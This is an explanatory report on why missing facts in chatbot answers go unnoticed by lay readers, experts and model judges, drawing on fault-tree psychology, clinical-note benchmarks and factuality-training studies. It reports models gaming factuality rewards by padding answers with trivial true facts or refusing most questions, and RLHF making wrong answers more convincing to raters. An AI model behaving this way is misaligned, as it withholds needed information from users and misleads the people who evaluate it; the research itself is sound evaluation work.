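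The new answers contained more facts, but a model judge preferred them to the original model's only 43.5 percent of the time, apparently because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The answer was that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, followed by many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance raised the preference rate to 54.4 percent, with 29.0 supported facts per answer.

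*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on training a medical model, describes a similar loophole. If the penalty depends on the share of statements that are false, the model can reduce it by adding true statements of little value. To counter this, the training penalized errors in core diagnostic statements more heavily. Padding produces a longer answer than caution does, but with either one the model can lower its penalty without including the fact that the reader needs.

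#### Refusals and very short answers

A reward can also favour not answering. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* examines KnowRL, a training method that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, on average, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds.

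The published KnowRL model's accuracy on 500 difficult factual questions rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent, but accuracy counted only the questions it attempted. Refusals rose from 10 to 93 percent, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. A reader would notice those refusals. The same incentive to refuse could lead a model to drop an uncertain sentence from a longer answer, which a reader wouldn't notice. These results don't show whether that happens, because KnowRL's reward is for short answers.

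FAITH produced very short answers. It had the highest precision on biographies of the five methods compared, at 37 percent against 35 percent for the untrained model, but its answers contained an average of only 0.4 supported facts, compared with 12 for the untrained model. The main cause was probably the very short answers in the training examples, rather than the reward. After training on these examples, the model's average biography fell from 274 words to 3.

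#### Rewarding coverage

Rewarding recall pushes models to include more facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) based part of the reward on how many facts from a checklist the answer covered. During training, that part of the reward rose from about 0.4 to 0.75, and answers grew from around 100 to 700 tokens (words or parts of words).

Developers also train models on human ratings, which can't correct an omission that the raters don't notice. Someone who doesn't know that cold remedies contain paracetamol has no reason to mark down an answer that doesn't mention it. If the warning makes the answer longer and less direct, they might prefer the version without it. This follows from how the method works, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

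The evidence that training causes omissions is thin, and much of it comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the method of Chen and colleagues, but precision on biographies rose by only 1.1 points and supported facts fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The repeat used about a tenth of the original training, so it doesn't refute the larger gains Chen and colleagues reported. The experiments also count all facts equally, whether or not they matter to the reader. They show that a badly designed reward can make answers less complete, but they don't show how many of the material omissions in today's chatbots come from training.

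### Telling the causes apart

An evaluator who has found a missing fact can often narrow down the cause without access to the model's internals, by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the fact appears. Each version needs several runs because answers vary from one attempt to the next.

For a retrieval system, LlamaIndex recommends checking the retrieved passages first. If the warning about cold remedies isn't among them, the search missed it. If the evaluator can't see the passages, they can paste the relevant page into the prompt and ask the original question again. If the answer now includes the warning, the search probably missed it the first time. If the warning is still missing, the model left it out even though it was in the prompt.

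The next step is to remove any instructions about tone, format or length. If the missing fact then appears, the evaluator can restore the instructions one at a time to find which one caused the omission. If the style is required, having the model write freely first and then rewrite its answer in that style may preserve more of the content. An outsider usually can't remove the standing instructions from a company's chatbot, but may be able to ask the underlying model the same question directly.

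Asking about the missing fact shows whether the model can supply it. The question should be neutral, such as "Does it matter what other medicines I take with paracetamol?", because a question that contains the answer can lead the model to repeat it. It's best to turn retrieval off, because a direct question changes what the system searches for and may bring up a passage that the first search missed. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the model could have supplied the fact without searching but left it out.

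If a model can produce a fact but omits it when no search or style instruction is involved, training is one possible cause, but outside tests can't confirm it. Researchers can compare versions of an open model from before and after a stage of training. With a closed model, an evaluator can usually only ask for the missing kind of information in the prompt and check whether the model then includes it reliably.

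## Why people outside the field do not notice the gap

All those tests start with a missing fact that somebody has already noticed. A reader from outside the field usually hasn't noticed it, because recognizing that a fact is missing takes knowledge that often isn't needed to spot a false one.

In the paracetamol example, anyone can check a wrong dose against the NHS page. But readers won't discover that the warning about cold remedies is missing unless they think to look up whether other medicines matter. People who know that cold remedies often contain paracetamol will think of this straight away, but they don't need the warning.

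The reader could instead find the warning by comparing the whole answer with the whole NHS page. But both statements in the answer are true, so nothing in it gives them a reason to do so. A false statement can also go unnoticed if it sounds right and nobody looks it up, but the reader can at least see it and doubt it.

Some gaps take no special knowledge to spot. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, a scientist asked how diffractive optics, a type of optical component, are made, and the system replied with mostly true statements about their properties and uses. Anyone who rereads the question can see that the answer doesn't address it. Another question was about how engineers had measured some microphones' performance. The system correctly named four types of measurement but left out the sound level and frequency used for calibration, the equipment and the test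 environment. The experts considered the answer misleading without these details because the results depend on them. Someone who has never calibrated a microphone would probably accept the four measurements as a full answer.

### Removed branches on a fault tree

Psychologists studied the problem decades before chatbots existed. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might fail to start. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort possible causes of failure into branches, to estimate how likely a system is to fail.

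Experienced mechanics took part in one version of the experiment. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group saw this tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree with three branches removed.

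The shorter tree still included "all other problems", so the cases from the missing branches belonged there. If those branches accounted for 40 of the 100 cases, for example, someone who noticed their absence would add 40 to "all other problems". People added too few cases to that branch. Fischhoff and colleagues found this insensitivity to omissions in both the college students and the mechanics.

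Later researchers call the effect pruning bias. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but that even they didn't fully allow for the missing branches.

In *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three of the possible reasons for the bias. The first is availability, meaning that people don't think of causes the tree doesn't list. The second is ambiguity, or uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to. The third is credibility, meaning that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes.

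*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes a more mechanical explanation, that people start by dividing the probability equally among the branches they see, then adjust too little for what they know. With seven branches, each starts with about 14 of the 100 cases. If three branches are removed, their cases should move to "all other problems", bringing its total to about 57. But someone who divides the 100 cases equally among the four remaining branches starts it at 25, and a small adjustment won't bring it close to 57.

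How well the fault-tree results apply to chatbots depends on which explanation is right. The availability explanation applies directly, since a reader who doesn't think of cold remedies won't notice that the warning is missing. The credibility explanation probably applies too, because a fluent answer seems to come from someone who knows what matters. But a person reading a chatbot's answer doesn't divide probabilities among categories, so if equal division causes most of the bias, the experiments are weaker evidence about such readers.

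The tree in the experiments had a line for "all other problems", which reminded participants that the tree might not list every cause. A chatbot's answer often has no such line, so its reader is worse off in this respect.

The 2005 paper also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased. Top experts in decision analysis were still susceptible. They specialize in making decisions and estimating probabilities, which is different from knowing the subject of a particular estimate. An evaluator who is skilled at testing language models but knows little medicine is in a similar position.

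### Half the facts, the same confidence

Consumer researchers, including Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, study a related tendency called omission neglect. People judge a product by the features an advertisement mentions and give little thought to the ones it leaves out. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, consumers with little information should make moderate judgements with little confidence, and ideally want to know more. Instead, people tend to rely on the information they are given. Warning them that something may be missing helps, but someone has to give that warning.

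A larger experiment tested whether people feel less informed when they have fewer facts. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 people in the United States read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school. A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side.

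People who had read only about half the information considered it as adequate as the control group considered theirs. The average difference was 0.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. They also felt just as competent to decide. Yet the missing arguments strongly affected what they recommended. In the control group, 55 percent favoured merging. Support was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the arguments for merging and 32 points lower among those who had read only the arguments against. People with half the information were also slightly more confident in their recommendation, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 65 for the control group.

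Half of the partly informed participants then read a second article with the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected them to keep their first recommendation, but this prediction failed. The two groups together now favoured merging about as often as the control group. The groups had started on opposite sides, and about two thirds of each kept their original recommendation, so their remaining biases partly cancel in the combined figure. Still, many people changed their minds after reading the missing arguments, and average confidence fell from 71 to 67.

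The experiment resembles reading an incomplete chatbot answer. The article made sense and contained nothing obviously wrong, but it lacked facts that would have changed many readers' decisions. Participants were curious to read more, rating their interest in a second article at 70 out of 100 on average. They would probably have read the missing arguments if offered them, but they didn't feel that they needed them.

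One weakness is that the adequacy scale also covered whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. A short article can be as trustworthy as a long one, so including those items could hide a real difference in how complete people thought the information was. But people also answered a separate question about whether they understood enough of the key details to make a good decision. Their answers averaged around two thirds of the maximum in every group, including the group that had read both articles.

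The school was also fictional, so nobody knew anything about it beforehand. A British Psychological Society summary notes that future research could look at subjects people already know a fair amount about. The experiment shows that people have little sense of a gap when they know nothing beyond the text, but not how much they would need to know to notice one.

A little knowledge of the subject may make matters worse. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) describes two experiments in which people made diagnoses from symptoms. Those given a little relevant knowledge became substantially overconfident, which affected their willingness to look for more information. In the first experiment, where everyone had to review all the information, they were less accurate than both people with no special knowledge and people with more of it. In the second, where participants could stop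 when they liked, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the evidence for overconfidence is stronger than the evidence for worse diagnoses. An evaluator who prepares by skimming one web page about paracetamol could become overconfident too, because the page makes the subject familiar and the answer agrees with the parts they remember.

### Lay and expert ratings of the same answers

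If lay readers don't notice what an answer lacks, their ratings should differ from those of experts. This matters for training as well as evaluation, because developers use people's preferences to train models. One such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people judge under a time limit whether a model's answers were right, and found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. The study looked at errors rather than omissions, and its models are now old. But an incomplete answer has the same advantage with a hurried rater, because it can look right without being good enough.

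In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) put 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health to GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo. For each field, ten experts (registered dietitians or clinical psychologists) and ten lay people chose the better of the two answers to each question. GPT-4 also chose, so both groups can be compared with the same judge.

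When GPT-4 judged answers in dietetics and mental health, lay people agreed with its choices 80 percent of the time in both fields. Dietitians agreed with it 64 percent of the time, and psychologists 60 percent. The experts agreed with one another more often, 75 percent of the time in dietetics and 72 percent in mental health. Because lay people and experts agreed with GPT-4 at different rates, they must sometimes have preferred different answers.

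The difference may rest on very few questions. All four rates are multiples of 4 percent, so the researchers probably calculated them over the 25 questions in each field. If so, lay people and experts differ by only four questions in dietetics and five in mental health, which is a small basis for the very strong statistical significance that Szymanski and colleagues report.

The experts' written reasons show that omissions affected at least some of their choices. One psychologist complained that two answers described a treatment approach without directing the parent to a professional, which implied that the parent should carry out the activities alone. Every sentence in such an answer could be true, and a parent might follow it without knowing that the approach requires a trained person. But dietitians and psychologists also objected to false claims and to the tone of some answers. The lay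 participants only picked the better answer overall, so their choices don't show whether they missed the same omissions or noticed them and cared less.

Several of the experts praised short answers, so they did not simply prefer more detail. One psychologist thought that a person in difficulty needed to be told to get help, rather than given a full overview of diagnosis and treatment. Experts can often judge which details a reader can do without, but someone outside the field has trouble doing so. They may miss an important gap in a short answer, or accept a long one because it looks thorough.

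### What experts notice

The ten scientists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* had about as much relevant knowledge as an evaluator can have, because the answers concerned their own papers. Recruited through a NASA research centre, they had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and asked twelve questions about them. A retrieval system built on Mixtral, an old open model, answered from the papers.

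In a two-hour session, each scientist first read the answers while talking freely about any shortcomings, then assessed the answers again with a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors. The table shows how many scientists reported each problem. The figures for the second reading are probably mainly new discoveries, since most of the scientists had already reported the most common problems.

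| Problem | First reading, no checklist | Second reading, with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Lacked details | 8 | 1 |
| Incomplete definition | 6 | 1 |
| Ignored a whole section | 4 | 1 |
| Incomplete references | 2 | 3 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Gap in a timeline | 0 | 1 |
| Invented all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

All ten scientists noticed that something was missing from the answers before they saw the checklist. They compared the answers with what they knew of the papers, so a missing central argument was obvious to them. One worried that readers who hadn't studied the papers closely couldn't tell that the system had ignored an important section or a whole paper.

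That is good evidence that knowledge makes omissions easier to notice, but it does not give a detection rate, because the researchers didn't have a list of every omission in the answers. A scientist who noticed one missing main point and overlooked three others counts the same in the table as one who caught all four. The study also had no group of outsiders read the same answers. A model developer on the research team classified errors in an earlier phase, but worked from the experts' written feedback, so that comparison can't show what an outsider would have noticed alone.

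The invented citations are a different kind of evidence because they are errors of commission, and the scientists were well placed to recognise a wrong reference to their own work. Yet only one of the ten deliberately checked the citations, and another noticed a mistake because it was in their own name. Eight reported invented citation details after reading the checklist question about them. The researchers suggest that the scientists didn't know how often language models invent citations, and that checking references is a lot of work in a limited session.

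Here the scientists had the knowledge but weren't looking for the error. The checklist probably helped by directing their attention, as a warning about missing information does in consumer research. It always came second, however, so some of the improvement may come from reading the answers again. It also added few new reports of omissions, at most three scientists for any one kind. Perhaps the experts had already found most of the gaps, or perhaps a general question such as whether an answer ignores a section still leaves the reader to think of the section. The scientists found the long checklist tiring, which limits how often anyone can use it. (Checklists designed for people without their knowledge raise further problems.)

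### Why experts miss omissions too

A study by Biro and colleagues (2025) suggests that an expert reader is not enough. The researchers deliberately put mistakes, including omissions, into material that physicians then reviewed. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and Fox and colleagues, who cite the study, describe the rate for plain errors as roughly the same.

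The physicians missed most of the omissions and most of the false statements, at similar rates. If they had missed omissions only because they couldn't think of the absent facts, they should have caught many more of the false statements, which were on the page. A likelier explanation is that they didn't read closely enough to find either. Fox and colleagues draw the related conclusion that particular difficulty in catching omissions seems characteristic of model judges rather than of reviewing in general.

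Given these low rates, a physician's approval is not proof that an answer is complete. Medical training may still help with this task, but measuring its value would require a group of lay readers to check the same material, and they might have caught even fewer omissions.

The NASA scientists appear to have done much better, and their circumstances may explain part of the difference. They had two hours to read twelve answers twice, or about ten minutes per answer. Their only task was to find shortcomings in answers about work they knew well. A doctor checking a draft between patients has less time and usually wants to finish and send it. But the two studies also used different material and measures, and a scientist could count as noticing incompleteness after finding a single gap. It is therefore unclear how much the extra time contributed.

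The evidence is stronger for knowledge than for attention or time. In several experiments, people who knew more showed less pruning bias, though it never disappeared. Attention clearly affects whether readers notice invented citations, and consumer research suggests that a warning also makes people more alert to missing facts. The effect of time is the hardest to isolate, because the studies of hurried readers didn't compare them with equally knowledgeable readers who had more time.

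The three also depend on one another. Extra time helps an expert compare an answer with what they know, but an outsider can spend it rereading true sentences without finding the missing fact. A warning that something may be absent could prompt an outsider to look for another source, while an expert might be able to name the missing fact immediately. To measure these effects properly, researchers would need to give lay readers and experts the same answers with planted omissions, and vary the time limit and whether readers are warned. They would also need to include complete answers, because readers who are told to expect a gap may report gaps that aren't there.

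## Why a model used as judge misses the gap too

Researchers have run that kind of experiment on language models, using planted omissions and intact texts for comparison. The models were much better at finding additions than omissions. Biro and colleagues did not find this difference among physicians.

### Inserted and deleted lines

The simplest test, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), gave 14 models original texts alongside copies with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 texts were poems, lists of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The task needs no expert knowledge, and a short program could solve it by checking each line in turn.

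Fu and colleagues scored the models on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed lines and lines wrongly listed as missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3 and GPT-4o 42.0. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

The researchers then inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems and code changes, and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. When they had to find deleted lines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5 on the poems, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8 and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2, and none of them scored above 36 on the code. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem even to someone who hasn't seen the original.

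Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on relevant parts of a text. The model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker in the copy wherever a line was missing. Claude's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, Llama's from 40.2 to 62.1 and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader.

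The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a bad sign for evaluation because a plausible answer may lack only one or two facts. But Fu and colleagues think the models did worse because they can recite a long deleted passage more easily than many scattered lines. A judge grading an answer doesn't have to recite anything, so the pattern may not apply to it.

All 14 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Letting a model reason before answering raised scores by about 8 percent, apparently because it could copy out much of the text again as it looked for gaps. Even a perfect score would not make a model a good judge of completeness, because an evaluator rarely has a complete answer to compare with, and the missing fact could be worded in many ways.

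*Judging Is Not Enumerating* covers a task closer to that situation, in which a model has to supply the missing items itself. It compares how well models recognize acceptable answers with how well they list them, using problems for which an algorithm provides the full set. Among Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, scores rose with model size from 0.60 to 0.77 for recognizing answers and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing them, but the gap remained around 0.3. Models from several other families showed a similar gap.

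This helps explain why the reviewing model in the same paper caught wrongly added entries in an answer key but hardly any missing ones. It could check an added entry directly, but it had to generate a missing one before it could check it. Having a model review a list can make the list less complete, because the model removes entries and seldom adds missing ones.

### Clinical notes with one planted error

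Fox and colleagues tested judges on a task companies already give them, checking an AI-drafted note against the transcript of a consultation. To measure detection, they needed notes that were complete except for one known fact. They couldn't simply use clinicians' notes, because those had gaps of their own.

They started with transcripts of simulated or scripted consultations. For each one, a model listed the facts that a note should contain, without seeing any note. Three further model checks looked for unsupported items, trivial or missing ones, and information that could not have come from the transcript. The researchers used the list to repair the existing note, then made a flawed copy by removing, adding or altering one fact. When they tested the listing step on consultations they had written themselves, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had written down.

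Removing a fact completely was harder than expected. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note, so deleting one sentence often left the information elsewhere. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. The others failed mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers also deliberately made some pairs in which part of the fact, or a second full mention of it, remained.

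The result was 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered statement. The main analysis uses 495 of them, because the other five came from consultations the researchers had used to develop a prompt.

The main measure is paired discrimination. The judge grades the clean note and the flawed note separately, and the pair counts as correct if the flawed one gets the lower grade. A tie counts as half. A judge that gives every note 8 out of 10 scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect judge scores 1. The test is lenient, because in practice an evaluator has only one version of the note.

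Fox and colleagues built eight judges by combining three choices. A judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once or combined its answers from eight attempts. The last two columns of the table show how often each judge flagged a note with an omission and how often it wrongly flagged a clean one.

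| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, added or altered | Paired discrimination, omitted | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
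| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The first four judges' low scores on omissions are unsurprising, because nobody had asked them to look for omissions, and deleting a sentence doesn't make the rest of the note any less supported. The other four are the better test because they were asked to look for omissions, and they scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

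The omission figures also include 57 pairs in which the note still stated the removed fact in full elsewhere, usually under a different heading. A doctor might reasonably say that such a note isn't missing anything. The best judge scored 0.53 on these pairs and 0.69 on those where no trace of the fact remained. Even the higher score is far below the 0.94 it reached on added or altered facts.

The researchers found a similar gap in most of the other judges they tried. G-Eval, an existing method that grades several qualities separately, scored 0.89 on added or altered facts and 0.57 on omissions. The researchers also wrote a prompt specifically to catch omissions, with eight worked examples. It scored 0.75 on added or altered facts and 0.64 on omissions, so the gap narrowed mostly because the prompt did worse on added or altered facts.

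### Flagging a single note

An evaluator usually has one note and needs to know whether to read it again. How much a judge's flag helps depends on its detection rate, which is the share of flawed notes it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound notes it flags. A high detection rate is useful only if the false-alarm rate is low, because a judge that flags every note will catch every omission.

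The two yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32 percent of the clean ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 notes have an omission. A judge that flags 40 percent of those and 32 percent of the rest would flag 80 notes with an omission and 256 without one. About 24 percent of the flagged notes would have an omission, compared with 20 percent of all the notes, so someone who read only the flagged notes would do little better than someone who picked notes at random. When the researchers combined the three runs for each note, the difference between the two flagging rates was small enough to be due to chance.

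The judges that gave scores raised fewer false alarms but caught very few omissions. The best flagged 8.3 percent of notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of clean ones. Raising the threshold, the score below which a judge flags a note, would catch more omissions but also flag more clean notes, because the two groups received such similar scores.

### Rewording, voting and prompt search

The three choices behind the eight judges are common ways to improve a judge, and each helped a little. Asking about completeness and asking for a score instead of a verdict each raised paired discrimination on omissions by an average of 0.05. Combining eight attempts added about 0.04. None of these changes produced a judge that could reliably pick out a single incomplete note.

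Fox and colleagues also tried rewording the prompt of a judge from their own company's product. The prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting that line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the detection rate to 25.6 percent, from 13.1 percent with the line deleted, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1 percent. This was the only rewording in the study that caught more omissions without raising more false alarms, but paired discrimination was still only 0.556.

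The researchers then used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, examines its mistakes and rewrites it. Starting from the best of the eight judges, GEPA found a prompt that did better on the consultations used to select it. On 47 consultations that GEPA had not used, paired discrimination rose by only 0.004. The new prompt caught 11 of 131 omissions, compared with 17 for the original, at the same false-alarm rate. An evaluator who had checked the new prompt only on the first set would have adopted a judge that was no better and possibly worse.

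These failures don't rule out a prompt that works, because the judges in these searches had to answer briefly and could not reason first. One search produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one, which takes more room than the judges had. The same prompt worked considerably better when the researchers later let the judge reason.

### How far the clinical-note results reach

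The study is a preprint led by a company that sells evaluation tools. It recommends the company's own method, so the company has a commercial reason to show that ordinary judges fail. The researchers have released the benchmark's notes, prompts and judgements, so others can check the results. But the physician who checked samples of the work is a co-author, and no outside clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions would count as documentation failures.

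The ban on reasoning is probably the most important limitation, because evaluators can often let a judge reason. On a subset of 151 pairs, reasoning raised one ordinary judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it hardly helped the prompt written to catch omissions. Judges that reasoned also got better at detecting added and altered facts, so the gap between the two kinds of error didn't close, although only 20 of the 151 pairs tested this.

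The main results also come from a single family of judge models. When Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini model, the scores were about 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered facts and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. The better design flagged 19 to 21 percent of the notes with omissions and no more than 3.6 percent of the clean ones. That is useful, though it still misses about four in five notes with omissions. The researchers could not turn off Gemini's reasoning, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

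Judges may also do better on real notes than on constructed ones. The best of the eight judges flagged 29.9 percent of 87 commercial-scribe notes with verified omissions, and 9.8 percent of 174 notes in which an earlier audit had found no failure. A real note often lacks several facts, which gives a judge more chances to notice that something is wrong. But the earlier audit had already found these omissions, so they may be easier to spot than most.

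### Answers to patients' questions

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were also close to chance on a different medical task, grading chatbot answers to health questions without a transcript to compare them with. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 and OpenBioLLM, which has extra biomedical training. They used three grading methods, ranging from a simple three-point scale to a checklist for each question.

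The measure was the chance that a judge would score a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 0.5 is again a coin flip. In the first dataset, clinicians had marked the omissions in 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. The judges' results ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. In the second dataset, with 1,281 conversations, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. This result is less independent of language models because GPT-4.1 had decided which of the clinicians' criteria each answer met.

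Clinicians who used these judges to find 90 percent of the incomplete answers would still have to read at least 90 percent of all the answers.

Judges flagged far more answers when they were given worked examples and told to look for missing information. In the second dataset, the share of incomplete answers that Llama flagged on the simplest scale rose from 4 to 47 percent. DeLucia and colleagues' conclusion that such changes only move the threshold for flagging an answer is broadly right, but not for every judge. Llama also became better at separating complete from incomplete answers, going from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on the same scale.

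A correct verdict can also rest on the wrong reason. In one case, both the clinician and the judge called a chatbot's answer about lifting weights during pregnancy incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, but the judge's critique cited a lack of advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. Adding that advice would make the answer longer but still leave out the warning that the clinician considered important.

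When the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched 24.6 percent of the time, had nothing in common 30.2 percent of the time, and partly overlapped in the remaining cases. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges under test, sorted the reasons into these groups.

The same sorting suggests why the judges and clinicians disagreed. When a judge passed an answer that a clinician considered incomplete, it usually showed no sign of noticing the missing information. When it rejected an answer that the clinician accepted, it mostly required details that the clinician considered optional. With worked examples, the judges noticed more omissions but more often dismissed the ones they noticed as unimportant.

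A judge can often agree with human annotators without finding any omissions, just because most answers are complete. If 90 percent of answers are complete, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the annotators 90 percent of the time. DeLucia and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Diekmann and colleagues, in which OpenBioLLM agreed with human annotators about missing content 89 percent of the time, but for this reason that figure alone may not show that the model can find omissions.

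DeLucia and colleagues, a university group working with different data, also found that judges have trouble telling complete answers from incomplete ones and that better prompts help less than the number of flags suggests. They did not test the judges on false statements, so their study can't confirm that omissions are harder to detect than other errors.

### Grading an answer alone

Evaluators often have a judge grade each answer separately, which can hide a large loss of content. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that trivial style rules make models write much less complete answers, and they had GPT-4o-mini grade the same answers in two ways. When it saw Llama-3.1-8B's normal and style-restricted answers side by side, it rated the restricted ones 23.4 percent less comprehensive on average. When it graded the answers one at a time, the restricted ones scored only 3.5 percent lower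 on average. For answers written without lists, separate grading showed no loss, while side-by-side grading showed a 12.9 percent loss.

According to the researchers, a short answer can be accurate and well written, and a judge that hasn't seen a fuller one has no indication that anything is missing. When the judge scored each answer on its own, normal answers averaged 8.54 out of 10, and answers written under a style rule averaged 7.94 to 8.54, depending on the rule. An evaluator who saw only those scores would think the style rules did little harm.

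The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the two methods measured different things. The separate grade combined four qualities, so a loss of content would affect it less than the side-by-side figure, which is for comprehensiveness alone. A short answer may also look worse than it is next to a long one. But the restricted answers did lose content. Human graders saw a similar drop, and when GPT-4o checked individual claims from three models' normal answers, about half were missing from the restricted versions.

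Fox and colleagues' judges also graded each note alone, and the researchers compared the grades afterwards. The judges' low scores therefore don't show how well a judge would do if given both notes together. It would probably do better, but the results for deleted lines suggest that it would still miss some omissions.

Side-by-side grading helps only when one answer contains the missing fact. If both answers leave out the warning about cold remedies, a judge can compare them carefully and still find nothing wrong with either. This is quite likely when the answers come from the same model or from models with similar training.

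### What the judge doesn't know

The judges in the clinical-note study had every relevant fact in the transcript. A judge grading the paracetamol answer has only the question and the answer, so, like the reader, it has to identify the missing point about cold remedies itself. It could fail because it never learned that cold remedies often contain paracetamol, or because it learned this but doesn't use it when grading.

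A current model probably has the relevant facts about cold remedies. On more specialized subjects, it may lack the facts needed to judge whether an answer is complete. Using the same model to write and judge the answer makes this worse, because any fact the model lacks will be missing from both the answer and the standard used to judge it.

Comparisons with specialists suggest that model judges lack some of the knowledge they need. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with lay people about which answer was better considerably more often than with dietitians or psychologists. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar problem in law. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a third model took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They scored 70 to 74 on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than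 90 percent. Another model's grading of the exam differed substantially from the human examiners'. Both studies concern overall quality, so they don't show how many disagreements were about missing facts.

Extra training in the subject doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the study by DeLucia and colleagues, OpenBioLLM, which has biomedical training, did no better than the general-purpose Llama model. On the simplest scale, without worked examples, OpenBioLLM flagged only about 1 percent of the incomplete answers. A judge that passes nearly everything isn't using whatever medical knowledge it has, so this result is weak evidence of how well a stronger medical model would do.

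An evaluator can test whether a judge model can supply a missing fact by asking it the same neutral question used to test the model that wrote the answer. If the judge can't supply the fact, rewording the grading prompt is unlikely to help, and the fact has to come from another source.

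## Scoring an answer against a list of required facts

A required-fact list lets a judge check for facts it couldn't have thought of itself. The list replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with one closed question per fact, such as "Does the answer state that many cold remedies contain paracetamol?" The judge needs no medical knowledge to answer that question.

The closed question needs strict wording, because a judging model trained on text about cold remedies may mark the warning as present in an answer that lacks it. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) instruct their judge to count a fact as covered only if someone who had read only the answer could be sure of it, and not if the fact is merely consistent with the answer.

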